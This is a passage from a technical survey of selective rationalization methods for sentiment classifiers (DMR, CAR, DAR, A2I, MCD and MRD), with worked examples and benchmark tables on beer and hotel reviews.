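SSR depends on human annotations to identify words the predictor should not rely on. A classifier trained on the full text can serve as a reference instead, and it needs only the texts and labels that every method already has. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built DMR around such a classifier in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*. They assume that a classifier should process a rationale much as it processes the full text. In their example, "great movie" should produce similar internal features and a similar prediction to "this is a great movie".

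Matching is harder for a beer review than in that example. The words left out of "great movie" are neutral, but the words left out of a smell rationale express opinions about appearance, palate and taste. The features of the rationale can match those of the full review only if the predictor ignores these opinions or the rationale includes them, so it matters a lot whether the matching trains the predictor or the selector.

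### The two matching terms

For the feature term, the predictor processes both the full text and the rationale, and each time produces a vector of features, for example at its max-pooling layer. In a batch of N texts, let uᵢ be the features of text i and vᵢ those of its rationale. The batch mean and the central moments of the full texts are

E(u) = (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ
C_k(u) = (1/N) Σᵢ (uᵢ − E(u))ᵏ

with the power taken separately for each feature. C₂ is the variance, and C₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is. The feature term compares these quantities with the same ones for the rationales, up to order five:

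L_f = ‖E(u) − E(v)‖ + Σₖ₌₂⁵ ‖C_k(u) − C_k(v)‖

This is the central moment discrepancy (CMD) for features between 0 and 1. Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues introduced it in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning* (2017) and used it to transfer classifiers between domains, for example from labelled book reviews to unlabelled electronics reviews. Over twelve such transfers, the penalty raised average accuracy from 75.2% to 79.8%. They chose five moments as a rule of thumb, and using three, four, six or seven instead changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

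The output term needs a teacher, which is a classifier that Huang and colleagues train on full texts beforehand. If p_t(y|X) is the teacher's probability for label y and p(y|Z) is the predictor's, the term is the cross-entropy between them:

L_o = − Σ_y p_t(y|X) log p(y|Z)

Training one network on another's probabilities in this way is known as distillation.

### A batch of two reviews

Suppose the batch has two reviews and the predictor has one feature, which is high for favorable text. The table lists the feature's values for the full texts and for two possible sets of rationales.

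| Input | Review 1 | Review 2 | Mean | Second central moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full texts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Rationales, set A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Rationales, set B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

For set A, the means differ by 0.1 and the second moments by 0.12, which gives 0.22 through order two. The third and fifth moments are zero, and the fourth adds 0.024, for a total of 0.244.

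For set B the feature term is zero, although each rationale has the other review's value. Shuffling the rationales within a batch never changes the moments, so the moments can be equal even when no rationale agrees with its own text. This limitation was unavoidable in the original application, where a book review has no counterpart among the electronics reviews. In DMR every rationale is paired with its full text, but the feature term doesn't use the pairing.

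The term also does not measure how features combine. Suppose two features are both 1 in one full text and both 0 in the other, while only the first feature is 1 in one rationale and only the second is 1 in the other. Each feature has the same mean and variance in both sets, so the term is again zero. Zellinger and colleagues prove that a distance of zero means identical distributions, but only when the comparison covers moments of all orders, including those that mix several features. The practical version omits the mixed moments.

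The output term does compare each rationale with its own text. Suppose the teacher gives the two reviews probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the positive label. If the predictor gives each rationale the same probability as its review, L_o is 0.33 per review, its minimum. If the predictor swaps the two probabilities, L_o rises to 2.08.

In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment*, Liu and colleagues object that agreement between outputs gives little evidence about which words produced them. A predictor that has learned the hyphen code can give the hyphen a 90% probability of "negative", the same probability the teacher gives the whole review.

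### How the matching reaches the selector

Huang and colleagues give the two networks different objectives:

min over the predictor of H_c(Y, Ŷ) + λ₃L_f + λ₄L_o
min over the selector of H_c(Y, Ŷ) + Ω(M)

Neither matching term sends gradients to the selector, which learns only from the ordinary classification loss and the limits on length and continuity. Matching therefore affects the selector only by changing the predictor used to compute this loss. Huang and colleagues argue that this indirect effect must be real because token F1, which depends only on the selector, improves.

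Suppose every review contains a hyphen, the selector keeps it only in negative reviews, and one of the predictor's features detects hyphens. That feature is 1 for every full text but for only half of the rationales. The means differ by 0.5, the second moments by 0.25 and the fourth by 0.0625, so the feature adds about 0.81 to L_f. The predictor can reduce this penalty by weakening the feature. The hyphen then predicts the label less well, which could push the selector towards other words.

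The feature term may also reduce interlocking, in which the predictor does badly on passages it has not trained on. DMR's predictor computes features for full texts, which contain those passages, but it gets no labels for them, so this is only weak training.

A flexible predictor can satisfy both terms and keep the code by replacing the hyphen detector with a feature that is 1 for a lone hyphen and for any full text with negative sentiment. The moments and outputs then match.

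With an ideal teacher, the output term does not change the objective. If p_t(y|X) is the true probability of the label given the text, and the selector reads only the text, then L_o averaged over all reviews equals the cross-entropy with the real labels for any rationale. It therefore favors informative rationales just as the MMI criterion does. The soft targets do make training less noisy, since a borderline review might have a target of 0.6 instead of a label of 0 or 1. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) gives this removal of noise as the reason a student can outperform a model trained on the original data.

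DMR can therefore help training avoid a degenerate solution, but it doesn't eliminate that solution. Liu and colleagues make a related criticism in the FR paper. They found that the predictor learns much faster than the selector, so even a corrected predictor keeps learning from uninformative rationales for some time.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* proposes a remedy, A2R, in which the matching term also trains the selector. A second predictor reads the whole text, weighted by the selector's probabilities, and the selector learns to reduce the gap between the two predictors' outputs. In one test on beer aroma, the rationale predictor was first trained on first sentences alone for 20 epochs, before joint training. A2R then reached a token F1 of 46.3, compared with 11.0 for RNP. In the same test on palate, both scored 0.6.

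### Gains over the base model

Huang and colleagues added their terms to CAR, a model that already had a defense against codes. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced CAR, which has a separate selector for each class. The selector for the positive class picks words from both positive and negative reviews, and it receives the true label during training. A discriminator then predicts whether the rationale came from a positive review. The selector is trained to make that prediction right when the review is positive and wrong when it is negative. A hyphen is useless as a signal because the selector can find one in a negative review just as easily.

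For a simplified case in which words occur independently given the label, Chang and colleagues prove that CAR selects words that are more common in texts of the given class. Praise for the taste is more common in reviews with a good smell score, so CAR does not protect against spurious rationales.

The token F1 scores, with 10% to 12% of words selected, were:

| Aspect | RNP | CAR | DMR |
|---|---|---|---|
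| Beer: appearance | 56.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| Beer: aroma | 57.3 | 40.1 | 54.3 |
| Beer: palate | 47.5 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| Hotel: location | 48.6 | 51.7 | 53.1 |
| Hotel: service | 39.1 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 33.0 | 31.2 | 33.7 |

DMR's largest gain over CAR is on aroma, where plain RNP still scores higher than DMR. Chang and colleagues attribute CAR's low aroma score to annotated passages that mix praise and criticism, because CAR selects only one side. DMR may not beat CAR on cleanliness. In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment*, Liu and colleagues list CAR's published cleanliness score as 33.9, not 31.2. The higher score is consistent with the CAR paper's statement that CAR beat RNP on every aspect except aroma, while 31.2 would contradict it.

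For this comparison, Huang and colleagues gave DMR's selector the true labels of the test reviews, on the grounds that CAR had used them too. According to the CAR paper, CAR produces a rationale for each class without the label. But scoring the rationale for the correct class requires the label, so the two procedures are probably equivalent. RNP selects its rationale without the label. Liu and colleagues omit DMR's classification accuracy from their tables because its selector receives the label as input.

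An ablation tests the terms more directly because it compares versions of the same implementation. Each cell gives token F1 with neither term, with the output term alone, and with both, in that order.

| Share of words selected | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9% | 45.2 / 48.3 / 50.6 | 33.2 / 34.7 / 35.3 | 45.3 / 49.1 / 50.3 |
| About 12% | 59.6 / 63.5 / 66.1 | 50.0 / 52.6 / 56.1 | 49.8 / 50.9 / 53.6 |
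| About 16% | 59.4 / 64.0 / 67.5 | 36.8 / 52.3 / 53.4 | 42.7 / 43.2 / 51.4 |
| About 24% | 60.8 / 61.0 / 65.1 | 52.2 / 53.4 / 56.0 | 37.5 / 39.2 / 48.1 |

Each term improves the score in all twelve settings, by three to four points on average, and this consistency is the best evidence for DMR. The 63.5 does not match its precision and recall, which give 61.7. The 36.8 for aroma is far below the scores at neighboring sparsity levels, which suggests a failed run. Huang and colleagues do not report the variation between runs.

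The ablation also shows a smaller gain from the matching terms on aroma, about 6 points compared with 14 in the first table. Without either term, the model scores 50.0 when selecting about 12% of the words, already ten points above the published CAR result. It selects slightly more words than CAR did, but its precision is also higher.

When rationales are longer, DMR's advantage over RNP depends on the dataset. In the FR paper, Liu and colleagues ran DMR's code on the beer reviews, selecting about as many words as the annotators had marked. DMR scored 70.7, 59.3 and 52.0 on appearance, aroma and palate, while their RNP scored 72.3, 58.1 and 65.5. They suggest that access to the label helps DMR mainly when the rationale is very short. DMR's published hotel scores are higher than those of their RNP on all three aspects.

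### Other ways to measure the discrepancy

Huang and colleagues also replaced CMD with two older measures. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples through a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of each pair of points. CORAL compares covariances, so it takes some account of how features vary together. With about 10% to 12% of words selected, token F1 was:

| Feature term | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
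|---|---|---|---|
| CMD | 64.7 | 54.3 | 51.7 |
| CORAL | 61.9 | 51.6 | 42.0 |
| MMD | 62.9 | 42.4 | 41.0 |

On palate, both alternatives score at least about nine points below CAR, which does no matching. Matching features therefore does not by itself explain DMR's results, because the choice of measure can turn a gain into a loss. Tuning may be part of the reason. Zellinger and colleagues got competitive accuracy from MMD only after searching for a good kernel width, whereas CMD worked with its default settings. MMD is also slower, because its running time grows with the square of the sample size, while CMD's grows linearly.

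### The comparison with INVRAT

DMR scored higher than INVRAT in eight of nine settings on the beer reviews. With 10 words selected for appearance, for example, token F1 was 48.6 for DMR and 29.3 for INVRAT. INVRAT scored higher only for palate with 20 words, 48.0 to 44.0. In these experiments, DMR's selector received the teacher's predicted labels instead of the true ones.

Huang and colleagues did not have INVRAT's data split, so they copied its published scores and trained DMR on a different split of the beer reviews. Chang and colleagues had chosen correlated reviews for INVRAT, whereas DMR used decorrelated ones, according to the FR paper. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022) tests both kinds of beer data and describes the correlated kind as more difficult.

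On appearance, RNP scored 8.1 when selecting ten words in the INVRAT experiments and 56.2 when selecting 12% of the words in the decorrelated reviews. The second score is higher partly because the selection is longer, but the gap between the two scores is far larger than the gap between DMR and INVRAT. Comparing DMR with INVRAT across these setups therefore can't show that matching removes shortcuts.

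### When the teacher relies on a shortcut

The main objection to matching is that the teacher trains on the same correlated data as the rest of the model, so it can learn the same shortcuts. Even a perfect teacher uses a shortcut that carries extra information. In the three-passage example from the INVRAT paper, the best full-text classifier uses both the smell passage and the overall verdict, so matching it favors rationales that include the verdict.

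An imperfect teacher can do more damage. Take the beer model in which brand links taste to smell, and suppose the teacher has learned to predict the smell label from the taste comments alone. It gives the positive label a probability of 75.6% when they are favorable. A predictor that receives favorable smell comments should answer 90%, but the teacher's average answer for such reviews is only 66.4%. The output term pulls the predictor towards that figure. The selector's classification loss changes as follows, with natural logarithms:

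| Rationale | No teacher | λ₄ = 1 | λ₄ very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell comments | 0.325 | 0.374 | 0.478 |
| Taste comments | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

The teacher increases the penalty on the correct rationale but not on the shortcut. The smell comments still have the lower selector loss at any λ₄, because DMR does not train the selector to match the teacher. If the selector also minimized the output term, the taste comments would have the lower loss once λ₄ exceeded about 1.6. Blocking these gradients from the selector weakens DMR's corrective effect but also limits the influence of a biased teacher.

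Experiments on ordinary classifiers show that students often inherit their teacher's faults. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, 2025) trained language and image models with methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts, then distilled them into smaller models. The students generally relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did. On test data where the shortcuts fail, models of the students' size trained without a teacher did about as well as the students. Larger teachers did not reliably help, and behavior carried over best between models of similar size. DMR's teacher and predictor are nearly the same size (100 and 102 hidden units), so the predictor is likely to copy the teacher closely, including its shortcuts. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) found that even incidental traits of image classifiers, such as a preference for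 texture over shape, can pass to the student.

The damage also depends on the method and on what the student can see. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) planted shortcuts in images and found that simple distillation fell almost to chance on test data, while a more advanced method still performed well. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) planted a shortcut in network data and found that distillation did not increase reliance on it. When only the teacher could see the shortcut, the student classified as well as before but became more overconfident. That setting resembles a rationale that leaves out the shortcut words, so the result suggests that a biased teacher does less harm once the selector has excluded them.

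These experiments don't involve a selector, but a baseline in the CAR paper does. Chang and colleagues trained selectors to maximize the output of a fixed full-text predictor, then showed the rationales to Mechanical Turk workers with the rest of the beer review hidden. The workers guessed the sentiment correctly in 70% to 86% of cases, depending on the aspect, but identified the aspect in only 48% to 53%, where chance is 33%. With RNP's rationales, they identified the aspect in 70% to 80% of cases. The full-text predictor evidently responded to opinions about other aspects of the beer, even in the decorrelated reviews. Part of the problem may be that it was never trained on fragments, which makes its output on them unreliable.

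## Judging the rationale with a frozen full-input predictor

In the CAR paper's baseline, the selector learned only from a fixed full-text predictor. In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment*, Liu and colleagues combine this kind of predictor with ordinary rationale training. Their method, Discriminatively Aligned Rationalization (DAR), is meant to prevent rationale shift, in which the predictor labels rationales correctly even though their meaning has drifted from that of the text. In an extreme case, the rationale is a single hyphen. In milder cases, the selector keeps some real evidence and adds a few words that the predictor has learned to use as a signal.

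### Testing RNP's predictor on whole reviews

A full text X contains at least as much information about the label Y as any rationale Z selected from it, so H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y|Z). A predictor that has learned what the words mean should therefore be able to label full texts too. Liu and colleagues trained RNP on the hotel reviews and then tested its predictor on complete reviews. Precision is the share of reviews labelled positive that were positive, and recall is the share of positive reviews that the predictor labelled positive.

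| Aspect | Share of words selected in training | Precision on whole reviews | Recall on whole reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 9.0% | 92.0% | 66.4% |
| Service | 11.6% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Cleanliness | 10.8% | undefined | 0.0% |

For cleanliness, the predictor did well on the rationales but labelled every complete review negative. This would happen if the predictor had learned a code in which some common filler word signals the negative label, since nearly every complete review contains that word.

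Another possible cause is that complete reviews were unfamiliar to the predictor, which had trained only on reviews with about nine-tenths of the words blanked out. But DAR's predictor also trains only on rationales and handles complete reviews well in most cases, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't necessarily cause such a failure. Liu and colleagues also trained five RNP models with different settings on the service aspect, and those with higher accuracy on complete reviews tended to have higher token F1.

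### How DAR trains the selector

DAR adds a second predictor and proceeds in four steps:

1. Train a full-input predictor f_t on whole texts and their labels.
2. Freeze its parameters.
3. Let the selector produce a rationale Z, and give Z to both f_t and the ordinary predictor f_p.
4. Update the selector and f_p to minimize the sum of the two cross-entropies and the usual penalties.

The objective in the last step is

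min over selector and f_p of H_c(Y, f_p(Z)) + H_c(Y, f_t(Z)) + Ω(M)

The second term affects only the selector, because f_t is frozen and f_p does not appear in the term. In DMR, Huang and colleagues' method, the teacher never receives the rationale as input and is used to correct only the predictor.

Whole reviews of both labels contain hyphens, so f_t has had no reason to associate them with either label. Suppose it gives the negative label a probability of 50% for a lone hyphen and 85% for "stale cereal grains dominate". Suppose also that f_p has learned the hyphen code and gives 99% for the hyphen and 92% for the phrase. The losses, in natural logarithms, are then:

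| Rationale | Loss of f_p | Loss of f_t | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-" | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0.703 |
| "stale cereal grains dominate" | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.246 |

RNP uses only the first loss, which favors the hyphen. The sum favors the phrase.

Unlike f_t, which is frozen, the discriminator in adversarial training learns to tell real samples from generated ones while the generator is still changing. A helper network that trains alongside the selector can learn from rationales that have drifted and adopt the same code. Freezing f_t prevents this, but it also means that a meaningless fragment that once gets the right answer from f_t will keep getting it, whereas a discriminator could learn to reject that fragment.

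### The alignment theorem

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens when all the losses reach their optimum. Its conclusion is that the predictor gives the same output for the rationale and for the whole text, and that this output is the true distribution of the label:

f_p(Z) = P(Y|X) = f_p(X)

The proof takes one equation from each loss:

- Training on whole texts gives f_t(X) = P(Y|X).
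- The frozen predictor's loss on the rationale gives f_t(Z) = P(Y|X).
- The ordinary loss gives f_p(Z) = P(Y|X).

These equations establish the first half of the conclusion but not the second. None of the losses contains f_p(X), since f_p never receives a whole text in training. A predictor that is right on every rationale could still be wrong on every complete review without any change in the three losses. DAR's predictor does well on complete reviews in experiments, but the theorem doesn't explain this result.

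The losses also may not be able to reach these optima together. The second equation requires a rationale from which f_t, without further training, can recover everything the whole text reveals about the label. In the three-passage example from the INVRAT paper, the whole review leaves 0.258 bits of uncertainty about the smell score, while the smell passage alone, which is the correct rationale, leaves 0.469. A selector that picks only the smell passage therefore can't satisfy the equation. The selector can get closer by also including the verdict, which is a shortcut.

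Even if all the equations hold, they concern only outputs, so Liu and colleagues' objection to DMR's output matching also applies to DAR unless f_t gives sensible outputs for fragments.

### Can a full-text classifier interpret fragments?

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that a classifier's output on inputs unlike its training data depends partly on its random starting weights and other settings, because it couldn't have learned from that data how to classify such inputs. They also found that with BERT on short movie reviews, replacing words with zeros, as DAR does, reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with BERT's mask token.

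A full-text classifier can also be confident about fragments that mean nothing to people. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Questions about a passage shrank to 2.3 words on average, with little loss in the model's confidence. When people answered the shortened questions, their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7. The passage stayed complete, so the model had more information than a sentiment classifier given only a hyphen.

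A selector could exploit such responses. Suppose f_t happens to give 90% to the negative label for a lone hyphen and 90% to the positive label for a lone "the". The selector can then keep the hyphen in negative reviews and "the" in positive ones. If f_p predicts the correct label from this code with 99% confidence, the two losses add up to 0.115, less than half the 0.246 for the genuine phrase. The frozen predictor therefore blocks a code only when its own predictions don't happen to match that code.

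Training on fragments reduces this risk. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points on average. On a dataset of sentence pairs, they also searched at random for fragments that preserved the model's confidence. The ordinary model was 1.5 points more confident on the best fragments than on the complete inputs. The model trained on fragments was 15.4 points less confident on its best fragments, so it was harder to find a few words that preserved its confidence.

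*Have We Learned to Explain?* proposes a similar evaluator, EVAL-X, which is trained on inputs with each feature kept at random with probability one half. On images of handwritten digits, one jointly trained selector kept a single pixel, from which its own predictor classified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. EVAL-X reached only 11.4% from the same pixels, close to chance. A companion method, REAL-X, trains the selector against such a predictor, and its selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. For text, the lower shares used by Hase and colleagues seem better suited to short rationales, because keeping each word of a 140-word review with probability one half leaves about 70 words and almost never as few as 14.

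Even a perfect evaluator of fragments can give a better score to an explanation that contains a code. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, prove that EVAL-X does not reliably rank explanations without codes above those with them. In the three-passage example, a perfect evaluator gives the indicated label a probability of 90% after reading the smell passage, and each label 50% after reading filler. A selector that always keeps the smell passage has an average loss of 0.325. If the selector also reads the verdict, and keeps the smell passage when the two agree and filler when they don't, its loss falls to 0.233, because it avoids confident predictions in doubtful reviews. The rationale now reveals whether the verdict agreed with the smell passage, although the verdict isn't in it. Puli and colleagues developed another score,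 STRIPE-X, that ranks the two kinds of explanation correctly.

### DAR's results on beer and hotel reviews

Liu and colleagues set the sparsity level close to the share of words that annotators had marked. All the models in their main comparison used recurrent networks. The token F1 scores were:

| Method | Beer: appearance | Beer: aroma | Beer: palate | Hotel: location | Hotel: service | Hotel: cleanliness |
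|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 72.8 | 65.9 | 51.0 | 48.6 | 39.1 | 33.0 |
| CAR | – | – | – | 51.7 | 41.1 | 33.9 |
| DMR | 70.7 | 59.3 | 52.0 | 53.1 | 43.3 | 33.7 |
| Inter-RAT | 57.3 | 64.0 | 50.5 | 39.1 | 37.2 | 34.9 |
| A2R, selecting words | 72.5 | 63.2 | 57.4 | 43.1 | 37.2 | 33.3 |
| A2R, selecting a sentence | 72.9 | 70.0 | 58.0 | – | – | – |
| DAR | 79.8 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 56.0 | 48.4 | 39.5 |

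DAR leads the next best method by 4.4 to 8.6 points on beer reviews and by 2.9 to 5.1 on hotel reviews. With only 10% to 12% of the words in the beer reviews selected, it scored 71.7, 68.5 and 58.2, again beating RNP, CAR and DMR on every aspect.

In one respect, the comparison favors the baselines that Liu and colleagues ran themselves. They reported those baselines' results at the best test F1, because their tuning might not have found the best settings, whereas they chose DAR's checkpoint by accuracy on validation data.

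The choice of baselines favors DAR. The table omits FR, an earlier method from the same group, which scored 57.1, 44.8 and 38.7 on the three hotel aspects. DAR scores lower than FR on location and less than a point higher on cleanliness. The RNP scores for beer come from the A2R paper, in which the selector kept one whole sentence. The FR paper reported 65.5 for a word-level RNP on palate, so DAR's lead over RNP on that aspect is either 15.6 points or 1.1, depending on which RNP score is used. Each DAR score comes from a single random seed.

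The beer reviews in these tests were decorrelated, so the results provide little evidence about spurious rationales. On correlated reviews, f_t can learn a shortcut, as DMR's teacher can.

### Starting from a bad predictor or selector

Two further tests start training from a deliberately bad state. The first is the test from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* in which the predictor initially trains on first sentences alone. These are usually about appearance, so they are uninformative about aroma and palate. More epochs of this pretraining make it harder for the selector to move to a better passage. Token F1 was:

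| Aspect | Epochs on first sentences | RNP | A2R | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 73.9 |
| Aroma | 15 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 74.2 |
| Aroma | 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 74.2 |
| Palate | 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 60.0 |
| Palate | 15 | 1.3 | 27.7 | 60.1 |
| Palate | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 59.8 |

DAR's scores hardly change with the length of pretraining, though on palate they are about seven points below its normal result. The frozen predictor gives the selector a second source of feedback, which the bad pretraining doesn't affect. The A2R paper suggests that A2R's failures in this test come from a saturated predictor, one so confident that its gradients almost vanish.

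The second test uses the planted code described earlier, in which the selector starts by learning to keep or drop the first word of each review according to the label. The RNP column repeats the earlier scores for codes of similar strength.

| How well the planted code matched the label | DAR accuracy | DAR token F1 | RNP token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted code | 86.0% | 66.6 | – |
| 63.2% | 83.1% | 55.7 | 43.9 |
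| 67.9% | 82.9% | 53.6 | 42.7 |
| 70.2% | 79.1% | 51.2 | 10.8 |
| 75.5% | 78.6% | 49.7 | 8.8 |

DAR avoids the collapse, but the strongest code still lowers its F1 by 17 points. Its accuracy falls along with rationale quality, which would give a user without annotations some warning that training had gone wrong. RNP, by contrast, reached 87.6% accuracy with its worst rationales.

### Correlations that the selector creates

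*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu et al., 2025) revisits where such codes come from. Each training step updates the selector based on the words it happened to keep and the text's label, which can link an uninformative pattern to the label. Cleaning the dataset cannot prevent this, because the correlation arises during training.

They test for these correlations with an attack. A second selector f_a, the attacker, learns to choose words that make the predictor give the wrong label:

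min over f_a of H_c(1 − Y, f_p(f_a(X)))

In one example, RNP selects only a full stop from a review with a positive appearance label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select one from a negative review and reverse the prediction. Genuine praise for the beer's appearance is harder to find in a negative review. The attack had a high success rate against RNP on all three beer aspects.

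The remedy, called A2I, trains the predictor to give each class a probability of 50% on the attacker's words:

min over f_p of H_c([0.5, 0.5], f_p(f_a(X)))

Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks. Afterwards, the attack succeeded about half the time, as it would against random guesses. Feng and colleagues used a similar remedy in 2018, training classifiers to be uncertain about shortened inputs. Reading-comprehension questions then shrank to an average of 5.0 words instead of 2.3, and accuracy did not fall.

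Real reviews often mix praise and criticism, so the attacker may find genuine evidence for the wrong label. Let p₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a favorable phrase and p₂ the share of negative ones. If the selector keeps the phrase only in positive reviews and the attacker keeps it in negative ones, the predictor's best response is to give the positive label the probability

(p₁ + p₂/2) / (p₁ + p₂)

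This is at least 75% whenever the phrase is no more common in negative reviews than in positive ones. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2, it is 90%.

The formula also applies to codes such as a full stop, which occurs in practically every review, so p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and the probability is 75%. The predictor can still classify correctly from the code, but the selector's loss when using it rises from almost zero to 0.288. The loss for the favorable phrase is 0.105, so the selector can lower its loss by switching to that phrase, although A2I does not rule codes out.

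Liu and colleagues expect the attack to help with the wrong aspect too. If a review has a positive appearance label but criticizes the taste, the attacker can select the criticism, and the predictor learns to treat it as neutral. Reviews in which the aspects disagree are rarer in correlated data, and the experiments used only the decorrelated beer reviews. With about 10% of words selected, token F1 was:

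| Aspect | RNP | RNP with A2I | FR | FR with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer: aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer: palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel: location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel: service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

Counting the beer tests at 20% and 30%, A2I improved both methods in all twelve settings, by an average of 5.2 points for RNP and 2.5 for FR. The smaller gain for FR is expected because sharing an encoder already discourages codes. All the text experiments used one random seed, but Liu and colleagues used five for their experiments on graphs, where the selector keeps nodes instead of words. On one graph dataset, adding A2I raised RNP's F1 from 36.4 to 40.0, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.5. A gain of a few points in a single run could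 therefore be chance, so the consistency across the twelve settings is better evidence than any one result.

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that degeneration is more severe when the selector and predictor are pretrained language models. With BERT and no continuity penalty, A2I raised FR's scores on the three beer aspects from 26.4 to 33.6, from 34.8 to 40.5 and from 30.9 to 33.3. These are still far below the scores with recurrent networks.

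## Criteria based on conditional independence

While DAR and A2I add terms to the MMI objective, two related methods from the same research group replace that objective in the selector's loss with a criterion derived from conditional independence. Minimum Conditional Dependence (MCD) looks for a rationale such that, once it is known, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label. Maximum Remaining Discrepancy (MRD) looks for the words whose removal changes the prediction most. Neither method needs environments, annotations or a separately trained classifier.

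### D-separation

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. D-separation is a rule for finding out from the graph which variables become independent once one knows certain others. It examines every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows on it point. At each intermediate variable, the arrows can meet in three ways:

| Arrows at the middle variable | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
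|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | brand → smell comments → smell label | open | blocked |
| Fork | taste comments ← brand → smell comments | open | blocked |
| Collider | smell score → overall verdict ← taste score | blocked | open |

A collider also opens if one knows a variable it affects. One blocked point blocks the whole path. If knowing the set C blocks every path between A and B, then C d-separates them, and they are independent given C, written A ⊥ B | C.

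The collider is the least intuitive case. Suppose the smell and taste scores are independent, each good with probability 1/2, and the verdict is favorable if at least one of them is good. Given a favorable verdict, the smell score is good with probability 2/3. If the taste score is also known to be bad, that probability rises to 1.

In the beer model from *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, the only path from the taste comments to the smell label runs through the brand and then the smell comments, so conditioning on the smell comments blocks it. The paper applies the same reasoning to the hyphen code, in which the selector keeps or drops a hyphen depending on the smell comments. The path from the mask to the label runs back through the smell comments, so conditioning on them blocks this path too.

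They generalize this into a theorem. Let X₋Z be the unselected words and X_R the parts of the text that directly cause the label. If the label causes nothing in the text, then

Z d-separates X₋Z from Y if and only if Z contains X_R.

The first half needs no assumption about the label. If a direct cause is left out of the rationale, its arrow to the label is a path with no intermediate variables, so conditioning on the rationale can't block it. The second half assumes that the label has no effects, so every path to the label goes through one of its causes, and conditioning on those causes blocks them all. Any rationale that contains all the causes therefore satisfies the criterion, even the whole text, so the sparsity penalty has to remove the text that isn't a cause.

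### Minimum Conditional Dependence

The full text X consists of Z and X₋Z, so Y ⊥ X₋Z | Z means that P(Y|X) = P(Y|Z). MCD measures the gap between these two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when they are identical:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log (P(y) / Q(y))

A single predictor f_P estimates both distributions, one from the full text and the other from the rationale. The two networks have separate objectives:

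min over the predictor of H_c(Y, f_P(Z)) + H_c(Y, f_P(X))
min over the selector of D_KL(f_P(X) ‖ f_P(Z)) + Ω(M)

Each round of training first updates the predictor, using the labels, the full texts and a copy of the rationales that passes no gradient back to the selector. It then freezes the predictor, produces the rationales again, and updates the selector with the divergence and the limits on length and continuity. The selector's loss therefore contains the predictor's output on the full text in place of the label.

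### Maximum Remaining Discrepancy

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* keeps this architecture but feeds the predictor the unselected words instead of the rationale. As long as the smell comments stay in the review, removing taste comments or filler leaves P(Y|X₋Z) equal to P(Y|X). Removing the smell comments changes it. MRD trains the selector to make this change as large as possible:

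min over the predictor of H_c(Y, f_P(X)) + H_c(Y, f_P(X₋Z))
min over the selector of −D_KL(f_P(X) ‖ f_P(X₋Z)) + Ω(M)

One equation in the paper reverses the two distributions, but the training loss and the code use the order given here. The selector and predictor now have opposing objectives, because the predictor learns to extract as much information as it can from the words the selector leaves out.

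MRD's predictor never trains on a rationale alone, so there is no reason to expect it to classify rationales well. The MRD paper reports no classification accuracy. To regain RNP's guarantee about unselected words, a user would have to train another predictor on the finished rationales.

### Smell, taste or noise

The values below show how the two criteria score different selections in the beer model with every link at 0.9. They are in bits, averaged over reviews. A lower divergence is better under MCD, and a higher one is better under MRD.

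| Words selected | Information about the label | MCD's divergence | MRD's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell comments | 0.531 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Taste comments | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Smell and taste comments | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |

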